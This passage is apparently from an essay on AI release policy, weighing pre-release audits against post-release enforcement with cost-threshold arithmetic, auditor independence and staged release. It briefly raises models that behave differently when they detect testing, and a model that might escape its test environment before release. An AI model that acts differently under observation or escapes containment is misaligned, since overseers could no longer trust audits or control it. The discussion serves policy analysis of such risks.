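This approach suits the many AI systems whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. A shop that recommends films shouldn't have to prove anything to an auditor before release. Enforcement after release can also draw on much more evidence. If a chatbot receives a million harmful requests in a year, 299 real requests arrive in under three hours, though the developer still needs a way to recognise the failures among them. A developer that also has to pay for the harm its system does has good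 reason to estimate p, L and D honestly before release, and it usually knows more about the system than any outsider.

The approach can fail when the company doesn't pay for all the damage it causes. Mowshowitz accepts some expected interference with outsiders when the damage is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay, but he thinks unbounded or catastrophic damage may be very different. If a wrong release would cost the public 50 times as much as a wrong delay, but the company would pay only a tenth of that, the company's own threshold is about 17% instead of 2%. It could follow the formula and still take far too much risk. Insurance can narrow the gap, although an insurer pays only up to the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

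Enforcement can also end in a demand for proof that nobody required before release. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether the case has merit. If a regulator had set this condition before the first release, OpenAI would have lost some time. Imposing it now would do much more harm because it would affect everyone who has come to depend on the product. Cen and Alur suggest reversing the presumption when the auditor's burden is too heavy. A legislature could do so for agents with wide permissions but not for film recommendations.

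### Doubting that any finding can be firm

Some critics think that current methods are too weak for either presumption to work well. Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo thinks test environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must find a way to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, shares his worry that embedded auditors will grow too close to their hosts, and expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, not technical.

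Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, has similar doubts about the four assessors who began work at OpenAI in November. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objects that their access is very narrow, that only two seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

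These critics worry about false confidence, though none of them calls for abolishing audits. The chatbot example shows how false confidence can do damage. Suppose a wrong release would do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong delay. Without an audit, the board would face a 20% chance of non-compliance and hold the chatbot back. After a strict pass, it puts that chance at 0.08% and releases the chatbot. But if there was a 10% chance that the tests would mislead, the true chance of non-compliance is 2.5%. The release then does on average 25 times as much harm as a wrong delay, so the public would have been better off without the audit.

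Misleading tests undermine findings of non-compliance far less than findings of compliance, because a harmful answer is harmful whether or not the chatbot detected the test. At lower stakes, passing a flawed test is still useful evidence. If releasing a non-compliant system is ten times as harmful as withholding a compliant one, lowering the chance of non-compliance from 20% to 2.5% is enough to justify release. Critics can answer that readers see only the word "complies" and never the 2.5%. Auditors could publish an estimate of the chance that their tests misled them, but hardly anyone knows how to make that estimate well.

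Doubt about the methods isn't enough to decide whether to release a system, either. If no finding can be trusted, someone who presumes non-compliance should hold the system back, and someone who presumes compliance should release it. Sceptics therefore need one of these presumptions to reach a decision.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who want proof before release and people who want enforcement after it often have different systems in mind. Someone picturing a chatbot that gives bad recipes and someone picturing an agent that breaks into hospital computer systems can both apply the cost formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Much of this disagreement goes away once both sides name the system and the worst harm they expect from it. The remaining dispute is over how likely the most advanced models are to cause a catastrophe, which no audit of a single model can settle.

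Releases also differ in whether they can be undone. Staged release is a popular compromise, but it relaxes the threshold only if it cuts the potential harm by more than it cuts the benefit. If a tenth of the users get the chatbot and harm and benefit both fall to a tenth, the ratio of harm to benefit is still 50 and the threshold is still 2%. If the developer picks customers it knows and watches them closely, so that the harm falls to a fiftieth, the ratio drops to 10 and the threshold rises to about 9%. This works for a service that the developer can switch off, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, or for one that might get out of its test environment before any release.

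Test quality is the difference that research could do most to reduce. An auditor can plant known faults in a model and count how many the audit finds. If audits kept finding nearly all of them, sceptics would have less reason to distrust a pass, while repeated misses would strengthen the case for another kind of proof. But planted faults may be easier to find than those a model develops by itself, so a good score wouldn't fully settle the matter.

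Who should bear the losses from delay is partly a question of fairness. A company that holds a model back loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. Patients and small businesses may lose something useful. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, adds that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. People who never chose to use the product bear much of the harm from a wrong release. Adding L and D treats a dollar lost by a shareholder like a dollar lost by a bystander, and someone who gives the bystander's loss more weight would lower the threshold.

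Waiting can be worthwhile even when the formula already allows a release, because studying model behaviour and validating safeguards lowers p. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to do both.

### Who should set the threshold

The auditor is well placed to estimate how much a pass changes the odds of non-compliance. In the chatbot example, a strict pass divides those odds by about 310 and a lenient pass by about 1.2. These factors depend on the tests and the assumed failure rates, but not on anyone's starting opinion or costs. A reader who started with a 50% probability of non-compliance instead of 20% would reach about 0.3% after a strict pass. Auditors should publish the factor and the assumptions behind it.

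Auditors shouldn't decide how much risk is worth taking. They have no special knowledge of what users lose during a delay, and nobody elected or appointed them to weigh that loss against harm to others. Their incentives would also distort the choice. An unpaid auditor has a reason to be strict, because they are blamed for a disaster but not for a late product, while an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

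The developer's management is accountable for the release, but it bears nearly all of D and only part of L. Vetoes such as those in OpenAI's proposal help because the most cautious reviewer effectively sets the threshold, but all the reviewers work for the company. Mowshowitz would ideally extend the veto to the board and technical staff, which would spread the power beyond one level of management but still give no one outside a say. OpenAI's November description of its process includes oversight by a committee of its non-profit foundation's board, which is further removed from sales.

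When harms fall mainly on outsiders, a legislature or regulator should set the maximum acceptable chance of non-compliance, and companies should be free to set a lower one. When harms fall on customers who understand the risk, management can reasonably set the maximum. In both cases, someone has to set the threshold before testing starts, because it determines how many tests the auditor needs and how much doubt about them is tolerable. A board that sees the results first can nearly always choose a threshold that the system meets.
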